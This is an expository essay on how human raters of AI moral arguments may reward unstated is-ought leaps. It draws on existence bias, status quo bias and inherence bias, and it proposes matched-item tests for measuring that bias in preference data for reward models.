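# Reducing unnoticed is-ought leaps when people rate AI moral arguments

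## Is-ought leaps, preference labels and reward models

An is-ought leap is a step from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what ought to be, with no value premise stated, as in "Everyone does it, so it's fine." The leap matters for artificial intelligence because developers train many language models on preference data, which records which of two answers to the same question a rater judged better. A rater is a person who compares or scores AI outputs to produce training data. If raters tend to reward moral arguments that make is-ought leaps, training will tend to produce more of them. Psychologists have tried several remedies for related biases, such as asking people to consider the opposite case. Nobody appears to have tried these remedies on is-ought leaps in preference data, so the evidence has to come from similar tasks.

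### Hume's gap and the missing premise

The point goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he remarked that writers on morality reason for a while using "is" and then switch to "ought" without comment. The passage is one of the most disputed in Hume, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*. On the reading that dominated the twentieth century, Hume meant that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises, so the premises could be true and the conclusion false. Philosophers such as R. M. Hare endorse that thesis under the name "Hume's Law". Logicians have built contrived counterexamples to it, but these look nothing like the arguments a rater meets. Other interpreters take Hume to deny only that strict demonstration can discover right and wrong, which leaves room for a factual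 argument to make a moral conclusion probable without proving it.

Organ donation gives a convenient example. Under an opt-in policy, a person becomes a donor by registering. Under opt-out, everyone counts as a donor except those who have recorded an objection. Suppose a user asks an AI system which policy is right, and a rater sees two answers:

- **Argument A:** Nearly every hospital here uses opt-in organ donation, so opt-in is right.
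- **Argument B:** Opt-out would save more lives than opt-in, and anyone could still refuse. Hospitals ought to use whichever policy saves more lives, so long as people remain free to refuse. So hospitals here ought to use opt-out.

A and B are both invented, and it doesn't matter below whether their factual claims are true of any real country. The middle sentence of B is a normative premise, a statement of value or obligation that connects the facts to the moral conclusion. Readers may well reject it, perhaps because silence does not seem like consent, but they can see exactly which sentence they disagree with, which they can't do in A because A leaves that premise out.

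Adding the normative premise "whatever policy most hospitals follow is right" makes argument A valid. The argument is still bad, because the new premise is doubtful, even though the inference no longer is.

*The Problem of Missing Premises*, a chapter on the logic of ordinary argument, describes how to make any argument valid by adding the premise that if the stated premises are all true, the conclusion is true. For A, this premise is "if nearly every hospital here uses opt-in, then opt-in is right", which just repeats the argument. A more general principle is more informative, but it may attribute to the author a commitment they never had. Perhaps A's author trusts common practice only in medicine, or only where doctors have had time to notice problems. So the added premise is partly a guess about what the author relied on, and it needs judging in its own right.

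An enthymeme is an argument with a missing premise or conclusion. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, tried to constrain how annotators guess the missing part. Annotators first had to identify the familiar pattern of reasoning behind a tweet, such as argument from negative consequences, and then write out the missing part so that the complete argument entailed its conclusion. In one tweet, the writer condemns a politician for mandating a vaccine but doesn't state the premise that such an act is morally wrong. That comes close to an is-ought leap. Other enthymemes lack only a factual premise, such as the claim in another of their examples that the vaccine causes infertility, so enthymemes are a broader category than is-ought leaps.

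### When an unstated premise is a fault

The definition of an is-ought leap describes only an argument's form, which isn't enough to determine whether a rater should mark the argument down. Argument A does deserve a lower rating, because hardly anyone would defend its missing premise if it were stated. That premise implies that opt-out would become right if most hospitals switched to it next year, and wrong again if they switched back.

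A different answer might be, "Opt-out would save forty lives a year here at no cost to anyone, so we should adopt it." This too moves from facts to "should" without a value premise, but the missing premise, that saving lives at no cost is good, is too obvious to need stating. Pastor and Oostdijk connect such omissions to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give no more information than the occasion requires. In keeping with that principle, their guidelines have annotators mark an implicit component only when it is controversial, as *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) explains. A similar rule would suit raters of moral arguments, though it would leave them to decide what counts as controversial. Someone who thinks it wrong for the state to presume consent would say that saving the forty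 lives does have a cost, which the answer leaves out.

Pastor and Oostdijk warn that readers fill in routine premises with so little effort that they can accept contentious ones without noticing. They cite research on slogans from the 2006 Italian election campaign, in which voters mostly did not challenge contestable claims that the slogans only implied. Pilot versions that made the same claims openly met immediate resistance. Campaign slogans are written to persuade and AI answers often are not, but readers seem to fill in the missing premises of both in much the same way.

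In a harder case, the writer treats a policy's survival as evidence of its merit: "Opt-in has lasted here for forty years, through several governments and two public inquiries that could have ended it, so it is probably worth keeping." The argument needs a factual assumption, that bad policies tend to get dropped, and some standard of what makes a donation policy bad. It doesn't prove its conclusion and isn't meant to. *The Problem of Missing Premises* objects to treating every argument that isn't deductively valid as one with a missing premise, because generalisations from experience, analogies and inferences to the best explanation would then all count as incomplete deductions. The strength of the evidence here depends on whether anything would have removed a bad policy. Surviving two inquiries that could have abolished opt-in is some evidence in its favour, but the policy's age would show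 little except inertia if nobody had ever reviewed it.

A leap is plainly a fault only if nobody would defend it, and a rater who accepts an unstated premise is not always biased. Even careful people disagree about where the gaps are. Pastor and Oostdijk had five annotators and two validators work through 1,482 tweets about covid and immigration over four months. Agreement on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme (an argument with a part left unstated) was 0.516 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This figure does not carry over directly to AI-written moral arguments, which are usually tidier than tweets, but it is a reason not to grade raters against one person's judgment that an argument has a gap.

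Some of the disagreement among raters will come from their values. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, staged debates between AI agents on whether free will exists, with another AI as judge. When they told the judge to score on logic, the empiricist debater won. When they told it to score on duty-based ethics, the result reversed, although the losing side had argued in much the same way both times. Human raters also bring their own standards, so two of them may disagree about Argument B because they disagree about consent, without either making a reasoning error.

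### Existence bias and status quo bias

Two biases could lead a rater to prefer A for bad reasons, and A's wording makes them easy to confuse. Existence bias is treating the fact that something exists or is common as evidence that it is good. Status quo bias is favouring an option because it is the current state, when its merits do not justify the preference.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, describe the status quo option as doing nothing or sticking with one's current or previous decision. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, suggests asking whether someone would still prefer an option after learning that it was not the status quo. If so, the preference probably rests on something else. Nebel uses "bias" neutrally and argues that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational; even on ordinary views,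 the burden of switching can justify staying put. The narrower definition used here covers only preferences that the merits don't support.

In the donation example, opt-in is both common and current, so status quo bias and existence bias both favour it. They would favour different systems in a region that switched to opt-out last month while every region around it kept opt-in. A rater living there with status quo bias would lean towards opt-out because it is now in force, while one with existence bias would lean towards opt-in because nearly everyone else uses it.

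The two biases also act on different parts of an argument. Existence bias makes A's inference from "most hospitals do it" to "it must be good" look sound. A rater with this bias should find "nearly every hospital abroad uses opt-out, so opt-out is right" about equally persuasive. Status quo bias makes A's conclusion attractive, whatever the reasons given for it. A rater with only that bias might recognise that A is a weak argument, choose it anyway because they like the conclusion, and be just as happy with a careful defence of opt-in that stated all its premises. In practice, one bias can strengthen the other. Nebel lists existence and longevity among the considerations that critics regard as irrelevant when people use them to defend the status quo, and separately lists a brute preference for whatever the current state of affairs is.

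*Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) argues that the tendency to favour existing and long-standing things depends on how much a person resists change. People are also poor at noticing status quo bias in themselves. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's subjects readily accepted that the group had shown it, but were slightly sceptical that they personally would. Asking raters whether the bias affected them is therefore unlikely to reveal reliably whether it did.

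### From a choice to a label to a score

When the rater picks A, the developer stores the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one. This record is the label, and in its simplest form it doesn't include the reason for the choice. The rater may have been persuaded by the is-ought leap without noticing it, or may have noticed it and preferred A for being short. Another rater may have concluded after careful thought that donation requires active consent, and chosen A for its conclusion. More generally, Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that a choice between two outputs might express a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim, social conformity or a misunderstanding, and that the recorded data is the same in every case.

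A reward model is a model trained on preference data to give outputs a score, which then steers the training of another model. The raters never supply scores, only choices, so the developer needs a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for turning paired comparisons into a scale. Write r_A for the score of Argument A and r_B for the score of Argument B. Then

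P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability that a rater prefers A depends only on A's score minus B's, which the logistic function converts into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a 1-point lead for A gives about 0.73, and a 3-point lead gives about 0.95. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

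Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from recorded choices. The reward model starts with poor scores, and for each recorded choice the training procedure computes the probability that those scores gave to the rater's choice. It then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices more probable, by reducing the average of −log logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the data. A confident wrong prediction adds a lot to this average, while a confident right one adds almost nothing.

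A small calculation shows what a leap can do here. Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and on the merits 45 of them would choose A. The scores that fit those choices put A behind by about 0.20. Now let 15 of the remaining raters switch to A because the commonness of opt-in struck them as a reason. With 60 votes out of 100, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by about 0.41. The formula treats the 15 switched votes exactly like the other 45. (A real reward model scores millions of texts with one set of parameters, so it will not fit any single pair this neatly.)

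The developer then trains a language model to produce answers that score highly. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. But as *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) notes, such methods still use preference datasets, so a bias in the labels can affect the language model under either approach.

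### The rater's leap and the designer's leap

The people who build the system can also make an is-ought leap, separate from any in the arguments that raters read. They may reason that because raters preferred answers like A, the model ought to give answers like A. The premise is a fact about what some people chose, but the conclusion is about what a machine should do. Spizzirri locates Hume's gap in this step. A reward model learns to predict what people do prefer, not what they ought to prefer, and more data of the same kind cannot close that gap.

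*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* also faults developers for substituting preferences for values. It traces this habit to economics, where the theory of revealed preference infers people's preferences from their choices. *Justice After Identity* (2026) takes a milder position, treating human preferences as evidence relevant to alignment, the project of making AI systems act in line with human intentions or values, but denying that they are its final standard. It adds that a majority's preference may conflict with individual liberty or the protection of minorities. Donation policy is an example, since a majority could favour a rule that overrides people with religious objections.

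A developer can reply by stating the normative premise, the same repair that worked on Argument A. The premise might be that a model ought to argue in the way careful readers judge best, because their judgement is decent evidence of what a good argument is. Spizzirri considers a move of this type, in which the designer assumes a normative framework and uses data only to fill in its details, and answers that it moves the is-ought gap without closing it. That seems right but less damaging than it sounds, because every moral argument, including Argument B, needs a value premise from somewhere, and people can contest a premise that is stated openly. Spizzirri's larger thesis is that any fixed specification of values becomes inadequate as AI systems grow more capable. This goes well beyond the labelling problem, which would exist even if the thesis were false.

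Debiasing raters addresses only the rater's leap. It can make the developer's premise easier to believe, since people who notice a missing premise give better evidence of argument quality than people who miss it, but it cannot supply the developer's premise. Suppose every rater learned to notice the missing premise in A, and 70 in 100 then chose B. The developer would know what 70 careful people preferred. The other 30 might have read B just as closely and rejected it because they think a body should not become available for transplant by default, and the vote count would not show which group was right.

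## Why people treat what exists as what ought to be

According to Argument A, opt-in is right because nearly every hospital uses it. Psychologists have found people making similar inferences about degree requirements, chocolate and pizza, and can partly explain how this happens. In nearly all of these studies, participants said whether they approved of a practice or would choose it. Raters have to judge an argument about the practice instead, so none of the results applies directly to them.

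### Approval that grows with age

In 2009 the social psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall argued that people treat the existence of something as evidence that it is good, a tendency called existence bias. If so, people might treat a longer existence as stronger evidence, which is known as longevity bias. *Longer is Better?*, from the University of Arkansas, describes five experiments in which the same three researchers tested for longevity bias.

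They began with two possible degree requirements for a university. They chose at random which requirement to present as the existing rule and which as a proposed change, and they varied how long the existing rule had supposedly been in force. Participants rated a requirement more highly the longer they believed it had been in place. Because the assignment was random, the merits of the two requirements can't explain the difference. (The status quo swap, a way of measuring bias in raters, relies on the same trick.)

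Participants might still have been reacting to the prospect of losing something, since people tend to give losses more weight than equal gains. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with no choice between old and new. They wrote four descriptions of acupuncture that differed only in how long people had supposedly practised it, and participants rated it more favourably when it was described as older. That could be a sensible inference, like the one from opt-in's survival of two public inquiries, because a treatment may have survived centuries of competition because it works.

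The remaining experiments were about matters of taste, where a track record should count for less. Participants found a painting more pleasing when they believed it was older, and they judged the look of a live oak tree the same way. Finally, everyone tasted the same chocolate. The researchers told half the participants that the brand had been on sale for three years and the other half that it had been on sale for 73 years, and the second group rated it higher.

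The researchers also asked the chocolate tasters to explain their ratings. People mentioned taste, texture, sweetness and smell. Nobody spontaneously mentioned how long the brand had been on the market or what other people thought of it. People called taste more important when they thought the brand was older, but the brand's age didn't affect any other reason they gave. The researchers concluded that reasoning and evaluation were separate processes here. But a brand that lasts 73 years probably does make decent chocolate, and people may have relied on that thought without reporting it. In either case, a rater swayed by how common opt-in is might sincerely say they chose Argument A because it was clearer.

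A related experiment provides weaker evidence. Smiley and Fisher reported in 2022 that people thought better of a technology if it was older than they were. They described aerogel, a real but obscure ultralight material, and told each participant that it was invented either 15 years before or after the participant's birth. The average ratings differed by 0.25 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is small by convention. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, repeated the experiment with 396 people and found a d of 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. The margin of error ran from −0.10 to 0.30, so the original estimate could still be right. Excluding participants who already knew about aerogel, and so may not have believed the date they read, along with those who misremembered the date, barely changed Wu's result.

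### Preferring the current arrangement

Opt-in is also the current system in the donation example, and the evidence on status quo bias is firmer. Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students, most of them first-year MBA students, a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. Some students received a neutral version of a question, in which every option was new, while others received a version in which one option was already in place.

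In one question, students chose how a highway safety commission should divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. When none of the four possible splits was presented as the current budget, only 18% chose to give 70% to cars. When that split was the current budget, 52% chose it, and when another split was, 16% did. Across all the questions, 46 of the 66 options followed the same order, chosen most often when they were the status quo and least often when they were an alternative to it.

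Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results with two equations. If N is the share of people who choose an option when nothing is current, then

share when the option is current = 0.17 + 0.83N

share when another option is current = 0.83N

When two options would otherwise split the vote evenly, the current one therefore wins by about 59% to 41%. Unpopular options gain the most from being current. By the first equation, an option with 10% support gains about 15 percentage points, and one with 70% support gains about 5.

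Suppose, as before, that 45 in 100 raters would choose Argument A on its merits. If raters behaved like these students, about 54 would choose it when opt-in is the current system, enough for a reward model to score A above B. But the students were choosing between policies, not arguments, so the shift among raters could be much smaller.

The current arrangement also influenced people when they could choose any amount instead of picking from set options. Students playing a water commissioner had to decide how much water a town should get during a shortage, and they had figures on how much the town and local farmers needed. They gave the town 153,000 acre-feet on average when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when the previous figure was 300,000. So they used the information about need, but their average still shifted by roughly a quarter of the difference between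 the two previous allocations.

A person's own earlier choice can have the same effect. In another task, students leased aircraft for an airline in each of two years and could switch fleets at no cost. When the first-year forecast was for bad business conditions, 43% leased the larger fleet. When that forecast came in the second year, after a good one in the first, 57% did. The groups were small, with 23 and 28 students. Still, a rater who has just endorsed opt-in during one comparison might lean towards it in the next.

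Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, checked whether the findings of the original 1988 study hold up. They estimated that, for the options they re-examined, the study had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects as large as those it reported. They then publicly registered their plans and repeated four of the questions with 311 American participants in one round and 316 in another. Participants who saw a status quo version had to identify the current option correctly before seeing the choices, so the results for those versions describe people who had noticed it.

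The safety budget question showed the clearest effect. In both rounds, the odds of choosing any given split were at least about two and a half times as high when it was the existing budget as when it was an alternative. Questions about investments and job offers mostly showed the same pattern, but several of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. The question about the colour of a new car showed little sign of a bias, although the 1988 study had found one.

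Xiao and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the difficulty and risk of changing. Someone who has ordered a car can change its colour by telling the dealer, and knows what will happen. Moving to another college means leaving friends and taking a chance on new colleagues, and participants may have had this in mind even though the question didn't mention it. Similarly, switching to an opt-out donation policy would require new records and a public campaign, and some people might become donors because they never heard about the change, so preferring opt-in for these reasons isn't status quo bias.

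People may also judge arguments for change more strictly. Blanchar and Eidelman (2024), in *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, pooled seven of their own studies (535 participants in total) and found that people demanded more justification for changing an arrangement than for keeping it (d = 0.69). Those who applied a larger double standard also tended to prefer the status quo more strongly. In five of the studies, participants looked for information that would help them scrutinize the alternative (d = 1.17), but showed almost no tendency to look for information that merely confirmed their view (d = 0.03).

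This finding may matter more for raters than the choice experiments do. Argument B supports a change, and because it states its premise, a suspicious reader has something specific to attack. A rater who examines B closely but accepts A without the same scrutiny could penalise B for the sentence that makes it the better argument. Nobody appears to have tested this with preference data.

### From an easily recalled fact to an obligation

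None of these experiments explains why existence should look like a reason in the first place. Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Bias in Explanation Underlies "Is"-to-"Ought" Inferences*, trace it to the way people explain ordinary facts. Their main example is the custom of giving roses on Valentine's Day:

1. Someone wonders, perhaps only for a moment, why people give roses.
2. The facts that come to mind first are about roses themselves, such as their beauty and sweet smell. Facts about their surroundings, such as that florists sell them all year, rarely come up so quickly.
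3. The person builds an explanation out of what came to mind: people give roses because roses are beautiful. The actual reason has more to do with trade, because sellers needed a flower that they could import in bulk in February from countries with milder weather.
4. Roses now seem the obvious choice, and it becomes hard to imagine the custom being any different.
5. Because the custom seems to have to be this way, it also seems good, and people feel that they ought to follow it.

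The error in the third step is inherence bias, which means explaining a common pattern by the nature of the things involved while neglecting history or circumstance. Tworek and Cimpian claim only that each step makes the next more likely.

Tworek and Cimpian argue that at the fourth step, people usually don't think of other beautiful flowers, such as tulips, because quick, intuitive thinking works with whatever is already in mind. This is their reply to the objection that an explanation based on beauty should remind people that the custom could have settled on a different flower. To support the move from necessity to obligation, they cite other research suggesting that people judge what is physically possible and what is morally permissible in overlapping ways.

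A rater wondering why hospitals use opt-in organ donation might think that donation is a gift and that a gift has to be offered, so opt-in seems to follow from what donation is. Remembering that some countries presume consent would weaken that impression, but the rater may never think of it. Once stated, the claim that a gift has to be offered is also a serious moral argument for opt-in. Inherence bias is a mistake about why a practice exists, so someone who makes it can still be right that the practice is good.

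Tworek and Cimpian ran five studies, three of which tested for a correlation between inherence bias and the tendency to approve of common practices. In the first, 122 American adults read six factual passages, written like press releases, about topics such as how much pizza Americans eat and how many drive to work. After each passage, participants rated on a nine-point scale whether things should be this way, or whether it was good that they were. Filler questions disguised the purpose. Separately, participants rated 15 explanations that appealed to the nature of things, such as the idea that black is associated with funerals because its darkness conveys how people feel there.

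People who agreed more with such explanations also approved more of the common practices. The correlation was .30, so inherence bias statistically accounted for about 9% of the variation in approval. The relationship remained after adjusting for education, reasoning ability, political views and belief that the world is just. The true correlation may be lower, since the margin of error extended down to .13 and a later attempt to repeat the study with 74 people found a correlation of .18, which could be due to chance.

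Some people agree with whatever they read, which could have produced the same correlation. To rule this out, Tworek and Cimpian asked 112 adults about both common and uncommon behaviour. Participants might read that people typically give roses on Valentine's Day, or that they don't typically give sweaters, and then rate whether people should give that gift and whether doing so was right or wrong. Inherence bias correlated with approval of the common behaviour but not of the uncommon behaviour. They also adjusted for performance on trick questions that have a tempting wrong answer, so a general habit of hasty thinking is an unlikely explanation.

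Tworek and Cimpian confirmed the pattern in a preregistered repeat with 168 people. In this larger sample, people with more inherence bias also disapproved more of uncommon behaviour. The effects were modest in both versions. Each extra point of inherence bias, measured as the gap between two nine-point ratings, went with about 1.5 to 2.2 more points of approval on a 100-point scale.

The pattern also seems to appear only when one thing is much more common than the other. Tworek and Cimpian did not find it in a further study where the difference was smaller. "Nearly every hospital uses opt-in" might therefore encourage the leap more than "slightly over half of hospitals use opt-in", although their materials contained neither kind of argument.

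The link between inherence bias, the tendency to explain facts by the inherent features of things, and treating what exists as what ought to be appears early in life. Tworek and Cimpian read 80 children aged four to seven a mock newspaper with familiar facts, such as that money is green, and asked whether each was good and whether things should be that way. Children with more inherence bias were more likely to say yes, with a correlation of .45. Some of the questions used to measure the bias were about whether a fact could ever change, so the measure also captured whether children saw the fact as necessary. The correlation remained when Tworek and Cimpian used only the questions about explanations. If children this young already reason this way, telling raters in the guidelines to avoid is-ought leaps may not be enough.

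### Changing the explanation

If inherent explanations help produce the leap, historical ones should weaken it. Tworek and Cimpian's last two studies tested this by changing the explanations people had in mind, and they come closest to directly testing a remedy for is-ought leaps.

The adult version had 267 participants. Half of them filled in a ten-item questionnaire designed to change how they thought. Its items were strongly worded historical or commercial explanations, for example that people give flowers because florists advertise well, not because flowers express feelings, or that paper, money and books are rectangular purely through historical accident. The answer scale offered one way to disagree and three ways to agree. The other half read matching statements with the explanations removed, such as that most books are rectangular. After a short picture puzzle, everyone rated the pizza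 passage and the five others from the first study.

| | Statements without explanations | Historical explanations | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with inherent explanations (1–9) | 6.28 | 5.64 | 0.53 |
| Approval of common practices (1–9) | 5.78 | 5.45 | 0.27 |

The historical explanations lowered approval slightly (d = 0.27). A randomly chosen person from the historical group would approve less than one from the other group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The average participant who read the historical explanations was still on the approving side of the scale's midpoint. The effect was statistically significant (p = .026), but the data are also compatible with an effect close to zero.

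It's also unclear which part of the questionnaire lowered approval. Tworek and Cimpian acknowledge that it works partly by making people less willing to trust the first explanation that occurs to them, so a general warning to distrust first impressions might have worked as well as the history did. A statistical analysis suggested that weaker belief in inherent explanations accounted for part of the fall in approval, but participants rated both after the manipulation, so the analysis can't show that one caused the other.

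Tworek and Cimpian told 48 children aged four to seven about six customs, and explained the same customs that they later asked about. They gave an inherent explanation for three and a historical one for the other three. For example, a child might hear that brides wear white because white is really bright, or because an important queen wore white at her wedding and everyone copied her. On a scale from 0 to 1, the children's sense that the customs ought to be this way averaged .74 after inherent explanations and .66 after historical ones (d = 0.36). The children were also somewhat less likely to say that a historically explained custom could never change, which fits the idea that a feeling of necessity comes before the feeling of obligation.

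Every child heard some explanation of the custom, so the difference could mean that the historical explanation weakened the inference, that mentioning brightness strengthened it, or both. The adult study included a comparison group that read no explanation, so it is better evidence that historical explanations lower approval.

The obvious remedy is to show raters how a practice arose. In an invented example, a short note above Arguments A and B on the labelling page could say that hospitals in the region adopted opt-in because the first transplant unit there copied its form from a blood bank. Opt-in would then look like one of several arrangements that might have caught on. An accurate note could also support the existing practice. If two public inquiries had examined opt-in and kept it, the note should make raters think better of it.

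The studies give only limited reason to expect this to work. Their examples, pizza, email and bridal dresses, are everyday customs on which few people have a moral position, but raters may hold firm views about organ donation that a sentence of history won't change. The adult participants also read deliberately one-sided statements, which a developer couldn't reasonably give to raters because they would bias the labels in a new direction. An accurate and balanced note might have less effect.

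More importantly, the participants never rated an argument. They became slightly less approving of common practices, but that doesn't show they got better at noticing a missing premise. A historical note that makes opt-in less attractive would reduce votes for Argument A somewhat, but it would also reduce votes for a careful defence of opt-in that stated all its premises. The note could even prompt a new leap, such as "Opt-in only exists because somebody copied a form, so there's no reason to keep it." This goes from a fact about history to a conclusion about what to do and, like Argument A, leaves out the value premise.

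### Raters who distrust what exists

In the studies described so far, people on average favoured what exists, but not everyone does. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* reports two studies in which people who resist change rated common or long-standing things more favourably, while people who accept change rated them less favourably. The paper also reanalyses earlier data and finds that the Americans who favoured a long-standing practice were those who identified more strongly as Republican.

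Other studies also find that people differ, although they don't always find a reversal. Blanchar and Eidelman (2021), in *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality*, found that some people are more prone than others to treat something as right because it has existed for a long time. Those people were also more likely to explain social inequality by intrinsic causes and to see it as legitimate, as the inherence account would predict. In Tworek and Cimpian's study of roses and sweaters, more conservative participants approved more of common behaviour and less of uncommon behaviour. In their study of the pizza passages, though, political views made no reliable difference, so a developer couldn't safely use a rater's politics as a proxy for the bias.

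Opposite errors can cancel out in a rater pool. Suppose that 50 of 100 raters resist change and 50 welcome it, and that 45 of the 100 would choose Argument A on the merits. Suppose also that, because opt-in is common, ten of the raters who resist change switch to A and ten of those who welcome it switch to B. A still gets 45 votes, so a reward model would fit the same scores as if nobody had been biased, even though 20 raters chose for a bad reason. A mixture like this may also explain why some experiments find no average effect, although Wu's replication did not test for it.

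Whether the errors cancel depends on who is in the pool. If the developer's next group of raters had 70 people who resist change and 30 who welcome it, and each type made errors at the same rate, 14 would switch to A and six to B. A would then win with 53 votes, even though the arguments were the same and no rater had become more biased.

A remedy that pushes everyone in one direction can also do harm. Suppose historical notes made existing practices less attractive to both halves of the original pool. Only five change-resisting raters might now switch to A, but 15 change-accepting raters might switch to B, leaving A with 35 votes instead of 45. The notes would have halved the errors in the first group and increased them by half in the second, but the developer would see only that a previously correct average had become wrong.

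## Measuring the bias in a rating task

If Argument A beats Argument B, the vote count doesn't show whether raters liked A's reasoning, liked opt-in, or leaned towards whatever hospitals already do. A status quo swap can separate the third explanation from the other two. All raters see the same arguments, but some are told that opt-in is the current policy and others that opt-out is. The method relies on a principle that Samuelson and Zeckhauser take from rational choice theory, that the labels on options should not affect what a person chooses. If A gets more votes when opt-in is labelled "current", the label has influenced the raters.

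### Building matched items

Argument A can't go through a swap as first worded. Its premise is that nearly every hospital here uses opt-in, which would be false in the version where opt-out is current. One solution is to put the current policy in a background note and have A appeal to hospitals elsewhere. An invented set of materials might look like this:

- **Background note:** Hospitals in this region currently use opt-in [or opt-out].
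- **A without its normative premise:** Most hospitals abroad use opt-in. People there register by filling in a form. So hospitals here ought to use opt-in.
- **A with its normative premise:** Most hospitals abroad use opt-in. Hospitals ought to do what most others do. So hospitals here ought to use opt-in.

Both versions of A have the same conclusion. The sentence about the form is filler that keeps their word counts equal, so that a difference in length doesn't affect the ratings. Argument B is unchanged except that "would save" becomes "saves" so that it reads naturally under either note. Each rater sees one note and one version of A, which makes four combinations.

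Changing the note measures status quo bias, while changing the middle sentence of A measures whether raters had noticed what A relies on. Someone who already saw that A depends on following the majority should think no worse of it when that premise is stated. If A loses many votes once the premise is stated, many raters had probably missed it, much as Italian voters resisted claims made openly but not the same claims implied by slogans. The combinations also show whether the two effects are connected. If being current helps A more when the premise is missing, raters may be accepting familiarity in place of the missing reason. If it helps equally either way, they probably just like the conclusion.

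The swap doesn't measure existence bias, because most hospitals abroad use opt-in under both notes. To measure it, a developer could also move the fact about foreign hospitals into the note, vary that fact separately, and use arguments that don't mention it.

Small differences in wording can spoil the comparison. In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues randomly assigned people to different wordings of five ballot questions about rights. In one version the measure would create the right, and in another it would remove an existing right. The framing changed the vote by 5 to 8 percentage points and affected the least informed people most.

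The exact wordings appear in the online appendix to *Status quo bias in ballot wording*. Support for gambling on tribal land was 71% when it would be new and 84% when it already existed. But the first question was about allowing "high-stakes gambling" and the second was about outlawing "any form of gambling", so some of the 13-point difference may come from people who disliked a total ban. The questions on same-sex marriage matched more closely, and support hardly differed (83% and 82%), perhaps because most people had already made up their minds.

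Point of view needs the same care. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that kept each moral conflict the same while varying the narration and question format. The judgments of four language models were fairly stable under superficial changes but shifted a lot with the narrator's point of view. Human raters may be steadier, but keeping the narrator and question format the same in every version takes no extra work.

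### Reversing the default in moral dilemmas

The closest published set of matched moral items tests language models for a different bias, omission bias, which is the tendency to judge harm from action more harshly than equal harm from inaction. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents each dilemma in two versions with the same two possible outcomes but opposite defaults. In one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's go-ahead, and the model must say whether to give it. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects, and the model must say whether to object.

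Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias, because the model leaves the deer to suffer in one version and lets it die in the other, so it isn't following a consistent view of what should happen to the deer. They count two "yes" answers as action bias, and one "yes" and one "no" as consistent.

Reporting all three rates matters because a model can avoid one bias by acquiring the other. Of the eight models in the main test, Gemini-2.0-flash had the least omission bias, at 6% of dilemmas, but also the most action bias, at 23%. Llama-3.1-70B had more omission bias (11%) but much less action bias (5%), and was consistent more often. Two of the prompts Lee and colleagues tried as remedies lowered omission bias on average but raised action bias. In a rating task, overcorrection would make the gap negative, meaning A would win more often when opt-out is current.

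The choice of dilemmas also affected how much bias the test found. Lee and colleagues started with 657 usable pairs and had five AI personas, each following a different ethical theory, answer them. They kept the 218 pairs on which at least two personas consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Omission bias averaged about 30% on these and about 12% on a sample of the rest. Contested questions are useful for comparing remedies because there is more bias to remove, but they would exaggerate the bias in a whole dataset, which a developer would need to estimate from a random sample of the questions that raters normally see.

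A language model can answer both versions without remembering the first, but a person would notice the swap. Developers therefore show each version to different raters, so the gap describes the group rather than any one rater. The gap could be zero because opposite biases cancel out, since *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* reports that people who welcome change mark down what already exists. Developers can check for this by measuring raters' attitudes to change beforehand and calculating the gap separately for each type of rater.

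### Catching blanket suspicion

A remedy could reduce A's votes by making raters suspicious of every argument that contains the word "ought". Control items can show whether this has happened. Some of them should contain no leap, as in this defence of opt-in: "Under opt-in, nobody becomes a donor without agreeing to it. Nobody should become a donor without agreeing to it. So hospitals ought to use opt-in."

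Other control items should leave out a premise that nobody would dispute, such as that donated organs shouldn't go to waste: "The cooling has failed in the room where the hospital keeps donated organs, and they will spoil within an hour, so staff should move them." Raters could compare this argument with a slightly weaker one that states all its premises. If the remedy makes them switch to the weaker one, it counts as a false alarm, because they are penalizing a harmless omission. Since people disagree about which premises are controversial, the developer should first show each missing premise on its own to a separate group, and keep only the items whose premise nearly everyone accepts.

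Developers can also ask raters directly whether an argument leaves out a premise that matters. Suppose that under ordinary rating they flag 60% of the real leaps and 10% of the harmless omissions, and that after a remedy they flag 80% and 30%. (These figures are invented.) The remedy seems to work if one counts only the leaps. Signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm, gives a different answer. Its standard measure is

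d′ = z(share of leaps flagged) − z(share of harmless omissions flagged)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Here d′ falls from 1.53 to 1.37. The raters object more often after the remedy, but they are no better at telling leaps from harmless omissions.

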